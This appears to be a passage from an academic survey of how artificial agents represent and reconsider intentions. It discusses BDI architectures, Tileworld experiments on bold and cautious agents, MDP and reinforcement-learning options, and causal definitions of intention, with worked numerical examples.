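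Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham developed a theory of how agents revise their beliefs and intentions together. Marc van Zee and colleagues then distinguished strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's intentions, from beliefs that do. They also emphasised that agents commit to times as well as goals. They proved that any procedure satisfying their rules for revision is equivalent to a ranking of possible states of the world together with a function that selects which intentions to keep. The ranking determines what the agent believes after learning something surprising. The theorem does not determine which intentions the function favours, so a designer could choose old ones, important ones or those that need few resources.

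Cariani classifies this kind of work as a theory of revision, so it does not determine when an agent should reconsider a decision that is still feasible. Announcing a concert in Washington does not make the New York entry inconsistent with anything, so the entry would stay in the database. Still, of the formal approaches, this one comes closest to representing adopted goals explicitly. An intention is an entry that the planner can read, and removing it changes what the agent can assume about the future.

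### One cycle of an agent program

Agent programs had such entries well before Shoham's proposal. PRS, an early BDI system, was first used to detect faults on NASA's space shuttle, according to Creel. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff listed air traffic control, telecommunications networks and medical services among the systems that were difficult and expensive to build with conventional software techniques. Rao's programming language AgentSpeak, published the following year, is a simplified version of PRS and similar systems.

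An AgentSpeak program consists mostly of plans that a programmer has written in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a context in which it applies, and a body of steps. The word "plan" here means a recipe, since the agent has not adopted it yet. Suppose a travel assistant is already arranging for its user to see the musical, and this has given it the subgoal of getting her to New York by Saturday. One cycle might go as follows:

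1. The assistant checks its messages, learns that the train is full, and updates its beliefs.
2. It picks one event to deal with from a queue. This time it is the new subgoal of getting to New York.
3. It finds the plans whose triggers match. They are to take the train, take a coach or hire a car.
4. It checks their contexts against its beliefs. The train plan requires a free seat, so only the coach and the car remain.
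5. It selects the coach and places that plan on top of the stack of plans for seeing the musical.
6. It chooses one of its stacks and carries out the next step, such as looking up coach times. If the step is itself a subgoal, the assistant adds it to the queue for a later cycle.

Until adoption at step 5, the coach and the car are both options. Afterwards, the coach is part of an intention that persists into later cycles, and the car is one of many recipes in the library. The program does not need to compare them again unless something goes wrong.

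The assistant adopts a means at this step. The goal of seeing the musical came from the user, and the subgoal came from a plan the assistant was already following. The basic cycle has no stage for comparing New York with Washington and choosing one, and no lasting store of attractive destinations. The programmer can write selection rules that favour some goals over others, but has to supply the comparison. AgentSpeak also has no built-in check that a new plan fits the agent's existing intentions, unlike IRMA, the 1988 design with a filter for incompatible options. The assistant could therefore book the coach while another stack was arranging a dinner at home on the same evening.

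### Goals with a status

Some later systems keep a record of each goal separately from the plans for achieving it. Jadex, a framework for writing BDI agents in Java, gives every adopted goal one of three states:

| State | What the agent does with the goal | What can change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Keeps it without pursuing it for now | It becomes active when no conflicting goal takes precedence |
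| Active | Selects and carries out plans for it | It returns to being an option if a conflicting goal takes over |
| Suspended | Sets it aside because a condition attached to it does not hold | It becomes an option again when the condition holds |

A travel assistant might have an active goal of getting its user to New York and a goal of finding her a beach holiday that is suspended because it applies only in summer. Its goal of clearing her inbox might be an option until the assistant has finished the booking. When the assistant achieves a goal or gives it up, the goal leaves the cycle.

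Jadex uses "option" in an unusual sense, for a state of goals that the agent has already adopted. The inbox goal is an option in this sense because it has been adopted but postponed. The Washington concert, if the user has merely said that it sounds fun, is an attractive option that may never enter the cycle. A designer who used the same label for both would lose the distinction between postponing a goal and never having adopted it.

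A goal's status can also be more or less stable. In one design, the agent ranks all its goals by priority and recalculates at every step which of them it can consistently pursue. A chosen goal becomes inactive as soon as a conflicting goal of higher priority becomes available. This agent explicitly represents which goals it is pursuing but has little of the commitment Bratman describes.

### Why steps are not enough

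Many BDI systems store only a procedure for achieving a goal. The travel assistant might store steps for buying a coach ticket, sending it to the user and reminding her when to leave, without any record that these steps are meant to get her to New York. Programmers call a goal stored this way a procedural goal, whereas a declarative goal describes the state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about.

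Suppose a friend drives the user to New York on Friday. If the assistant has stored only the steps of its plan, it still buys the ticket, because it has no goal to compare with its new belief that she has arrived. It also continues if the theatre burns down, since none of the steps mentions the theatre. And if another routine is getting her to Washington for the same evening, the steps may not reveal that the two destinations conflict.

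A declarative goal also lets an agent keep its goal when a plan fails. If the coach breaks down, an assistant that still has "in New York by Saturday" in memory can try the car instead. In AgentSpeak, a failed plan can make the whole intention fail. The agent language CAN instead represents a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), where *s* is the condition for success, *P* is a procedure and *f* is the condition for giving up. The agent uses *P* to try to achieve *s* until it believes that *s* or *f* holds.

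An agent also needs this to follow Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies. Even a blindly committed agent has to recognise when it has achieved its goal, which it cannot do if only the programmer knows what the goal is. A single-minded agent must also be able to judge whether the goal is still possible.

A programmer could add these checks by hand, for example by making the assistant confirm before every purchase that the user is not already in New York. This may be enough for a small program, but someone has to add the checks to every plan that serves the goal and remember to update them. Procedures are still useful, because they save the agent from working out a route to New York from first principles, and because some tasks, such as greeting each visitor, have no end state worth describing.

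Even with declarative goals, the checks can still be hard to carry out. Recognising success is often simple, but recognising that a goal has become impossible can require a search through everything the agent might still do. CAN avoids that search by relying on *f*, so the agent recognises only the kinds of failure that the programmer thought to include. Detecting a conflict between two goals also requires knowledge. To detect that "in New York on Saturday evening" conflicts with "in Washington on Saturday evening", an agent must know that its user cannot be in both cities at once.

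## Simulations of when commitment pays

Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies do not determine when an attractive new option should make an agent reconsider its plans. The architecture that Bratman and colleagues proposed in 1988 has a component that decides this, but their paper leaves its exact rules open. Later researchers therefore compared possible rules by running simulated agents in a grid called Tileworld.

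### How IRMA limits deliberation

The architecture became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. Its four stores hold the agent's beliefs, her desires, a library of recipes, and the plans she has adopted. Suppose she has decided to read a certain book today but has not decided how to get hold of it. Four processes then shape what she does next:

1. A means-end reasoner finds the gap in her plan and proposes ways to fill it, such as going to the library or a bookshop. It can wait until the gap threatens the plan.
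2. An opportunity analyser proposes options when something changes around her, whether or not they serve an existing plan. If a friend rings with a spare cinema ticket, it proposes the film.
3. A compatibility filter compares each option with her adopted plans. If she has a meeting during the film, it removes the film.
4. Deliberation weighs the remaining options against each other and adds the winner to her plans as a new intention.

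The filter turns the screening of options in Bratman's theory into a step a programmer can build. The options it removes depend on how much of her plan the agent has filled in. If she intends to buy a book with cash, the filter should block a lunch that would use up all her cash. If she hasn't decided how to pay for the book, it should allow the lunch, because she can buy the book with a credit card.

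The filter has to work quickly, and some mistakes are acceptable. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues allow for "leaky" filters, which let through some incompatible options and so waste some deliberation. They also allow for "clogged" filters, which block some compatible options and may make the agent miss a good one.

An agent with only a filter would be stuck with plans she made before she knew all the relevant facts. IRMA therefore also has a filter override, which works alongside the filter and specifies when the agent should consider an incompatible option anyway. If the film meets one of the override's conditions, she deliberates about whether to see it or go to the meeting. Otherwise she ignores it.

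Deliberation may still favour the meeting. The override affects only whether the agent makes the comparison, so it can make the agent persistent without adding a bonus to the adopted plan's value. Such a bonus would build in bootstrapping.

### Rosie and the picture tube

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider, and bold when it carries on. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display, planning to replace the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. The paper describes six things that might happen next:

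| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because deliberating costs more than the improvement is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because the deliberation changes nothing |
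| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last two cases, Rosie installs the worse tube but would have chosen the better one after deliberating. Only the first is a mistake once the time and effort of deliberating are counted. An observer who saw only the finished repair could not tell the two cases apart.

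No override can avoid every mistake of this kind. If one triggered exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the option that triggered it without deliberating. A designer therefore has to choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie may do best to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If tubes are all much alike, Rosie should probably ignore spares. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

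### What the override may cost

Screening saves effort only if it takes less effort than the deliberation it prevents. Suppose an agent meets 100 incompatible options, and each takes 1 unit of effort to screen and 10 to deliberate about. If 10 percent trigger the override, the agent uses 100 units on screening and 100 on deliberation, compared with 1,000 units if it deliberated about every option. But if screening took 9 units per option, the total would again be 1,000. In general, screening saves effort only when *c* < (1 − *f*)*D*, where *c* is the effort of screening an option, *D* is the effort of deliberating about it, and *f* is the share of options that trigger the override.

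If deliberating about an option also takes just 1 unit of effort, deliberating about everything takes 100 units, whereas screening first takes 110. With screening, the agent would also miss any good options that the override failed to catch. Screening with an override is therefore redundant when deliberation takes almost no effort.

### Scoring points in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, used a simulated grid to evaluate a version of IRMA. An agent moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and slides tiles into holes. Each hole covers one or more neighbouring squares, and the agent earns the hole's points by filling all of them. Obstacles block some routes, and holes appear and disappear while the agent works. The grid is an abstract version of an office in which a robot delivers messages.

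The agent adopts the goal of filling one hole and has to decide whether to switch when another appears. In the simplest version of deliberation, it chooses the hole with the highest score. A more sophisticated version estimates each hole's "likely value", which Cariani writes as:

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ))

Here dist(a, h) is the agent's distance from the hole, and the sum covers the tiles needed to fill it. The tile distances presumably count double because the agent has to walk out to each tile and push it back.

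Suppose hole A is worth 12 points and is four steps from the agent. It needs two tiles, which are one and three steps from the hole. Its likely value is 12 / (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. Hole B is worth 9 points, is two steps from the agent, and needs one tile that is two steps from the hole. Its likely value is 9 / (2 + 4) = 1.5. An agent that considers only the score chooses A, but B offers more points for the walking involved.

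Pollack and Ringuette's override is simpler. It triggers when the new hole's score exceeds the current hole's score by more than a threshold, *v*. If the agent is heading for B when A appears, A's score is 3 points higher. With *v* = 2, the agent deliberates, finds that B has the higher likely value, and carries on, so its caution brought no benefit. With *v* = 5, it ignores A. If it is heading for A when B appears, the difference is −3, so with any threshold of zero or more it ignores B, the better hole. With a sufficiently negative threshold, the agent deliberates about every option, which makes it fully cautious.

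In this example, the override saves little computation, because deliberation requires only a few additions and a division, and the override itself requires a subtraction. The threshold would be more useful if working out a hole's value required a long search for a route around the obstacles.

### Reconsidering by the clock

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that differ in how often they reconsider their plans. Cautious agents reconsider at every clock tick, others after a fixed number of ticks, and bold agents only after finishing what they are doing. Cariani would rather call bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans can be bold. He reports that they did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

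In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge give more detailed results for a simplified Tileworld. Their grid is 20 squares wide and contains no tiles, so the agent scores by walking to a hole. It can move diagonally and see the whole grid, and every hole is worth 10 points. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score. They varied how fast the world changed, on a "dynamism" scale from 1 to 80, and how many time steps planning took (0, 1, 2 or 4).

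When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28, and worse beyond that. Dynamism is the pace of the world relative to that of the agent. If the lifetimes of holes are measured in ticks of the world's clock, a hole at dynamism 28 lasts 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, and a new one appears every 2 to 9 steps. The longest walk on the grid is 19 steps, so holes often disappear before an agent can reach them.

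The bold agent never replans while carrying out a plan, so it apparently keeps walking to a hole after the hole has disappeared. This is more commitment than Bratman recommends, and more than that of Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which would drop a goal it believed impossible. Some of the bold agent's trouble in fast-changing worlds may come from chasing holes that no longer exist rather than from ignoring better ones.

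The bold agent's success in slow-changing worlds is also hard to interpret. When planning is free, it gains nothing by planning less. It may do better because the cautious agent keeps abandoning walks partway to head for nearer holes, or because deliberation takes time that the planning cost leaves out. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The runs with longer planning times provide clearer evidence that limited resources make commitment useful. When planning takes four time steps, a cautious agent that is eight moves from a hole plans before each move and needs 40 time steps to get there. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12. Schut and Wooldridge found that slow planning reduced the cautious agent's performance most.

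### An agent that adjusts its commitment

A designer who knows how fast the world will change can choose between bold and cautious agents in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust its commitment while running. They treated reconsideration as metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. They used a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in which deliberating is an action, so at each moment the agent can either take the next step of its plan or deliberate. The estimated value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the loss from the delay.

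Suppose deliberation has a 20 percent chance of leading to a change worth 10 units, so its expected benefit is 2 units. If deliberating uses up 1 unit, it is worthwhile, but if it uses up 3, the agent should carry on with its current plan. It is difficult to estimate the benefit without deliberating.

In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge estimate it from two quantities, the agent's average distance from all the squares on the grid and the number of new holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. The agent carries on as long as:

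distance to its hole < average distance / number of new holes

The right-hand side can be read as a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest new hole. The more holes have appeared, the closer one of them is likely to be. Suppose the agent is four steps from its hole and its average distance is ten. After two new holes, the right-hand side is 10/2 = 5, which is above 4, so the agent keeps its goal. After three, the right-hand side is 10/3, or about 3.3, which is below 4, so the agent reconsiders its goal.

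The agent does not know when or where holes have appeared, so it estimates their number from how fast the world changes. Under this rule, it reconsiders sooner in a fast-changing world and less readily as it nears its goal. Suppose its hole is 11 steps away and its average distance stays at ten. If it expects a new hole every two steps, it reopens the decision after three steps, because it then expects 1.5 new holes and the eight steps left exceed 10/1.5, or about 6.7. If it expects a new hole only every five steps, it never reopens the decision on the way.

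When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every level of dynamism. As planning time increased, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still count it as the better agent because it moved much less. But an agent that spends more time planning has less time to move, and the effectiveness measure does not penalize movement. Moving less is therefore an advantage only where movement itself uses up a resource, such as battery power.

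The adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. But slower planning also means that replanning takes more time, which is a reason to do it less. Russell and Wefald's general model subtracts a penalty for time, but the Tileworld rule does not. This may help explain why the adaptive agent lost its lead over the bold one.

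### How far the results travel

Researchers can use Tileworld to test whether holding on to goals can be better than reconsidering them at every step, which is hard to settle by argument. The simulations also identify two quantities that matter, the rate at which the world changes and the time it takes to plan, and both presumably matter for a delivery robot too. But a dynamism of 28 has no significance outside the grid, and a smaller grid or longer-lasting holes might well change the point at which caution starts to help.

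The experiments provide less evidence about whether adopted goals need a separate representation, because they compare ways of using a stored goal and include no agent without one. All of Schut and Wooldridge's agents store an intended hole, even the cautious agent, which chooses again before every step and so behaves much like an agent that weighs everything afresh.

Schut and Wooldridge's grid also leaves out much of what makes plans useful to people. No one is waiting for the agent at a particular hole, and its plan is only a route, with no details to fill in later. Because the agent intends to reach only one hole at a time, every other hole counts as a rival, even one it could visit with a small detour. The compatibility filter therefore plays almost no role. If coordination with others is one of the main benefits of commitment, these simulations may underestimate how often commitment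 is worthwhile.

The simulations may also overestimate how well an agent can adjust its commitment. Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent accurate information about how fast holes appear, and kept that rate constant during each run. They recognised that these assumptions were demanding and proposed that future agents learn the rates themselves. An agent that was still learning would sometimes hold on to a goal too long or give it up too soon.

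### Cariani's cheaper test

Cariani thinks designers need a general rule for reconsideration and that none of the Tileworld rules is adequate. Pollack and Ringuette's threshold works only when the score is what matters. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 97 and is heading for an 8-point hole 12 steps away when a 3-point hole appears two steps away. The new hole would let it finish much sooner, but the score difference is −5, so the agent ignores it. Kinny and Georgeff's rule applies to any task, but it bases reconsideration only on elapsed time. Cariani expects an agent to do better if it reconsiders when its circumstances or desires change.

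One way to generalise the threshold is to replace the score with overall desirability, so that the agent reconsiders when a new option is sufficiently more desirable than its current goal. A minor problem is that a threshold of, say, 5 is meaningless until desirability has a scale. The more serious problem is that if deliberation consists of comparing how desirable the options are, an agent that compares them to decide whether to deliberate has already done most of the deliberation.

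Cariani also criticises the adaptive rule because average distance and the number of new holes are only two of the many things that bear on whether to deliberate. The rule ignores how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. Ignoring the points did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiment, because all the holes were worth the same, and Schut and Wooldridge deliberately withheld the positions of new holes. Average distance is also useful because new holes tend to be closer to an agent near the centre of the grid than to one in a corner. It is about 13 steps from a corner and about 7 from the centre. If two new holes had appeared and an agent was four steps from its own hole, it would keep heading for that hole if it were in a corner (13/2 = 6.5) and reconsider if it were near the centre (7/2 = 3.5). The rule would still not help the agent that wants exactly 3 more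 points.

Cariani also doubts that the rule deserves to be called metareasoning. The agent runs a simple test on its surroundings, and describing the test as a comparison between the values of acting and deliberating adds little. The rule is metareasoning in a weak sense, but so is any decision about whether to think again. He takes Bratman's emphasis on habit to support simpler tests.

His own proposal uses what he calls known determinants of desirability. A determinant is any factor that affects how desirable an option is, such as a hole's score or distance. It is known if the agent can check it, or estimate it reliably, at little or no cost. The override triggers if a new option is much better than the current goal on at least one of these features:

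dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current goal) > τᵢ

Each feature has its own threshold, τᵢ. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which the score is the only feature. The agent compares an option only with an intention that concerns the same decision. For example, it compares a new hole with the intended hole because both are candidates for the hole to fill next. If the agent's plans do not yet settle the decision that an option concerns, the override does not apply, and the agent can consider the option in ordinary deliberation when the decision becomes relevant.

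The features can differ from the ones that deliberation uses. Cariani suggests that an agent could have a full method for evaluating options and a rough model of that method, and consult the rough model only to decide whether to reconsider. The idea comes from research on explainable AI, where a second program gives users an approximate account of what influenced a more complicated program's decisions.

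Suppose an agent in a version of Tileworld without tiles is heading for a 5-point hole six steps away. The override triggers if a new hole is worth over 3 points more or is over four steps nearer. The agent then deliberates by comparing the holes' points per step, which is about 0.8 for its current hole.

| New hole | Gain in points | Steps nearer | Override | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
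| 4 points, 1 step away | −1 | 5 | Triggers | 4.0 |
| 9 points, 15 steps away | 4 | −9 | Triggers | 0.6 |
| 7 points, 3 steps away | 2 | 3 | Does not trigger | 2.3 |

The first hole is a good opportunity, and the agent takes it. The second makes the agent deliberate, but it keeps its plan. The agent misses the third hole, which is better in both respects, because neither improvement is large enough on its own. A designer could add points per step to the list of features, since it is easy to calculate here. But a feature that combined everything relevant would be overall desirability again.

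For the agent that wants to reach 100 points, Cariani similarly treats progress towards that total as a separate feature. This works, but someone has to realise that the feature matters. Although the formula is the same for every task, the features and thresholds still have to suit each one.

The override also triggers more often as the list of features grows. If each of ten features has an independent 5 percent chance of triggering it, about 40 percent of incompatible options will get through. The designer can raise the thresholds, but the agent will then miss more options like the 7-point hole. This is likely to be a practical problem for agents outside the grid, where many features can be easy to check. The traveller with tickets for New York, for example, could check the concert's price, its date, the distance to Washington and how much she likes the artist with almost no effort. Cariani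 has not tested his rule against the others, and calls for simulations that do so in Tileworld and other environments.

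## Agents that maximise value without intentions

The agents in Schut and Wooldridge's simulations all stored an intended hole. Decision theory also describes agents that store no intentions. They act only on the value of future outcomes, yet an observer could easily think they were committed to a goal.

### Choosing without a memory

The standard model of such an agent's problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A discount factor, γ, can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

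The value of a state, V\*, is the most reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give an equation for it that amounts to:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. An optimal policy chooses a best action in every state. Neither value is calculated from the agent's earlier choices, so the agent can act optimally without a record of them.

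An agent moves along a line with positions numbered from 0 to 10. Each end has a goal worth 10 units, each step subtracts 1 unit, and there is no discounting. From position *x*, walking to 0 is worth 10 − *x* and walking to 10 is worth *x*.

1. The agent starts at 5, where each goal is worth 5. It steps towards 0, though it could just as well have gone the other way.
2. At 4, the goal at 0 is worth 6 and the goal at 10 is worth 4. The agent carries on as if committed.
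3. Something pushes it to 6. The goal at 0 is now worth 4 and the goal at 10 is worth 6, so it turns round and walks to 10.

Until the push, the agent behaves much like Bratman when he picks one of two equally good bookstores and sticks with it. But nothing inside the agent marks 0 as an adopted goal. It persists only because its first step brought one goal nearer, which is the simplest form of Bratman's "snowball effect".

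Switching at 6 is correct. The agent cannot regain what it lost by stepping towards 0, and sticking with 0 would leave it 2 units worse off. It has no arrangements to cancel, and nobody is relying on it.

### When remembering the choice pays

This agent needs no memory because it knows the exact values, can look them up without any deduction, and has a state that includes everything relevant. Suppose instead that each comparison of the two goals deducts 0.5 units from the agent's total. An agent that compares them at every position from 5 to 1 loses 2.5 units, half the value of the walk. An agent that compares them once and remembers the answer loses 0.5. It does better still if it compares them again after a push, because at position 6 another comparison deducts 0.5 units and gains 2.

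A complete table of optimal actions would make these comparisons unnecessary, but it must first be computed. In a Tileworld without tiles, a state consists of the agent's position and the set of squares that contain holes, so an *n* × *n* grid has *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, count 4,608 states for a grid three squares wide, 1,048,576 for one four squares wide, and about 10³² for one ten squares wide. They could compute exact policies only for the smallest grids. Their approximate policies beat a BDI agent on a grid seven squares wide but lost to it on one twenty squares wide.

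Remembering a choice can also help when estimates are noisy. Suppose the agent misjudges which goal is better 30 percent of the time at positions 4 and 6, independently on each visit, but always judges correctly further out. If it compares the goals at every step, it will sometimes turn back at 4 and start again from 5. It then takes about 5.9 steps on average to reach a goal, while an agent that sticks with its first choice takes 5. But the agent could also turn back less often by remembering its past estimates and averaging them, in which case it would be storing evidence rather than a decision.

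A partner gives the agent a different reason to settle on one end in advance. Suppose she has to choose an end to wait at, cannot see the agent, and meeting her is worth 3 extra units. If the agent settles on 0 and tells her, it can expect 5 + 3 = 8 units. If it leaves the question open, she has to guess, so they meet half the time and it can expect 6.5. Once she is waiting at 0, a push to 6 no longer makes the agent switch to 10, because going to 0 is worth 13 − 6 = 7 units and going to 10 is worth 6. A maximiser can also make this choice if its state includes her waiting at 0. But she is there only because the agent settled on 0 in advance and she could rely on that.

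A designer can put any kind of memory into the state, including a field for the adopted goal. A policy could then send the agent left from 6 when the field contains 0, and right when it contains 10. The theory of MDPs is therefore compatible with intentions. It implies only that the agent does not need a record of its past choices when the rest of the state captures everything relevant to future rewards and the agent has an optimal policy based on the rest of the state.

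### Translating plans into policies

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to translate between BDI plans and policies. To extract a plan from a policy, one follows the policy from the agent's present state, assuming each action has its most likely result, until the value reaches a peak. The state at the peak is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. On the line, the optimal policy yields a plan to walk to 0 if the agent is at position 4, and to 10 if it is at position 6.

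They also prove that a BDI agent's plans will match an optimal policy if its deliberation always selects the best intention, its means-end reasoning always finds the best plan, and it breaks ties as the policy does. The condition on deliberation is hard to meet because the agent in the classic BDI design chooses a goal before working out how to reach it. It cannot tell which goal is best without knowing how much effort each would take and how likely the agent is to achieve it. On the line, for example, both goals are worth 10, so only the walking distance makes one better than the other. Simari and Parsons think this explains why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

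To turn a plan into a policy, Simari and Parsons assign each successive step a higher value. If the plan is to walk from 5 to 0, the five steps get the values 1 to 5. A standard algorithm then spreads values to the other positions, so that an agent that strays will return to the path. An agent pushed to 6, for example, goes back to 5 and continues to 0, as a committed agent would. But they call the policy a "snapshot" of the BDI agent, because it may no longer be valid once the agent switches to another intention.

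A single policy can also cover all of a BDI agent's intentions. For every state, it records the action the agent would take after deliberating there and adopting an intention. Building this policy takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. The policy also loses the agent's commitment, because it has only one entry for position 6, whereas a committed agent's action there depends on which goal it has already adopted. The policy could reproduce that behaviour only if the state included the adopted goal, so it would still rely on a record of that goal.

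### Courses of action with a stopping rule

In reinforcement learning, Sutton and colleagues call a course of action that can last several steps once the agent has chosen it an "option". It is clearer to call this an RL option, since it is quite different from an attractive option. An RL option has three parts: the states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each state. An RL option for opening a door might be available only when there is a door, have a policy for grasping and turning the knob, and stop when the door is open.

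Agents usually run RL options in what *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) calls a "call-and-return" fashion, choosing one, following it until it stops, and only then choosing again. Suppose the agent on the line has an RL option for walking to each goal, and each stops only when the agent arrives. At position 6, the agent will go left if it is following the RL option for 0, and right if it is following the one for 10. A running RL option is thus an explicit record of a choice. It controls what the agent does and prevents the agent from starting another until it ends.

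Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better by interrupting RL options. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* explains that the agent drops its current option when it expects a better outcome from starting a new one. On the line, this makes the agent turn round at 6, like the maximiser without a memory.

Something similar happens when a program learns its own stopping rules. In the option-critic method, training adjusts both the policies and the stopping rules to maximise reward. According to *When Do Options Help?* (2026), the resulting rule ends an RL option exactly when continuing is worth less than choosing again, but this rule does not explain the method's performance. Training may produce RL options that end after almost every step. To prevent this, researchers add a penalty for stopping, called a "deliberation cost". In *When Waiting is not an Option*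 (2017), the penalty made RL options last longer and end mostly at intersections, where the agent had a real decision to make.

With a deliberation cost of 3 units, the agent on the line would keep heading for 0 at position 6, because switching would gain only 2 units. It would turn round at position 7, where switching would gain 4. Once the agent has learned a stopping rule, it can apply the rule without comparing the goals again. In this respect, the rule is like the habits that Bratman thinks usually determine whether people reconsider.

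Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, argue that a fixed cost is hard to tune, and that a cost based on how long an RL option has lasted can lead to overcommitment. They set the cost equal to the current RL option's lead over its best rival, or to zero if it has no lead. A cost of 2 would therefore protect walking to 0 at position 4, but nothing would protect it at position 6. In Pinball, a simulated navigation task, their agent succeeded in 52 percent of its first ten episodes after they moved the target, compared with 18 percent for an agent with a fixed cost.

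This is a sensible way to adapt to change, but it is hardly commitment in Bratman's sense. The protection disappears as soon as a rival becomes better, which is when an intention would start to make a difference. Ammoura and colleagues also show that a program cannot learn a useful cost just by maximising its reward minus the cost, because it would do best to set the cost to zero, so they had to give the cost a separate training target.

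RL options also don't play much of the role that intentions play in planning. An agent starts an RL option as soon as it chooses it, whereas a person can decide on Thursday to fly on Sunday. The agent can choose a sequence of RL options, which is closer to a plan. But the basic framework has no filter that rules out an RL option for conflicting with a goal the agent has adopted for later, unless the designer includes that goal in the state.

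### Choosing means and ends together

Simari and Parsons' point that an agent cannot identify the best goal without considering the means also bears on Bratman's theory. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, attributes to Bratman the claims that forming an intention precedes planning and ends deliberation, and that it prompts a switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The abstract rejects both claims on the basis of reinforcement learning, where planning can be understood as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions.

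The argument uses tasks with several stages. Suppose a red door leads to room X 70 percent of the time and to room Y otherwise, while a blue door has the opposite odds. The best prize in X is worth 8, and the best in Y is worth 2. The red door is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, and the blue door is worth 3.8. If the prize in Y rises to 15, the red door is worth 10.1 and the blue door 12.9, so someone who simulates what will happen switches to blue. According to the abstract, experiments often find this sensitivity to later rewards and the odds of reaching them. If people choose by simulation, they evaluate the prize and the route to it together, rather than adopting an end first and then thinking about means. An intention is then at best simultaneous with planning.

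Bratman would probably begin his defence, reconstructed here from his earlier work, by accepting that people consider means before settling on an end. Someone deciding whether to visit his sister will think about the fare. The planning theory requires only that, once he has decided to go, he normally treats the visit as fixed when he reasons about everything else. Evidence about what influences the original choice does not contradict this.

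Bratman could add that people cannot simulate everything. Ten possible actions at each of six stages make a million sequences, and prior plans would filter out many of them. Also, someone who runs a simulation on Thursday has to retain the result or work it out again to get to the airport on Sunday. The abstract uses "planning" to mean simulation, whereas Bratman's plans are states that can outlast it.

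This defence seems largely successful, but it gives up the claim that people always choose ends before means. The objection has more force against the classic BDI design, which follows that order. It is an empirical question whether people, once they have made a choice, simulate only what they have left open. Evidence that people are sensitive to odds and rewards when they choose does not answer it.

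### Reading intentions off behaviour

If a BDI agent causes harm, investigators can look up its intentions in the program. A trained policy may not list any intentions, so some researchers define intention by an agent's behaviour or by the causal structure of its decision.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. Take the patient who expects a filling to hurt. If staying at home were also guaranteed to repair her tooth, she would be just as happy to stay at home, so she intends the repair. If staying at home were guaranteed only to cause the same pain, she would have no reason to prefer it, so she does not intend the pain. Their formal condition compares the agent's policy, π, with an alternative,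 π̂:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π

The set Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. This allows an agent to act for several reasons at once. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she also receives.

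Ward and colleagues build their definition on one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. As they describe the earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. They object that the agent may have no control over that outcome. Suppose a video recommender gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot cause. On the earlier definition, it intends the user to watch only in that case, whereas on theirs it does so only when its own choice determines whether the user watches.

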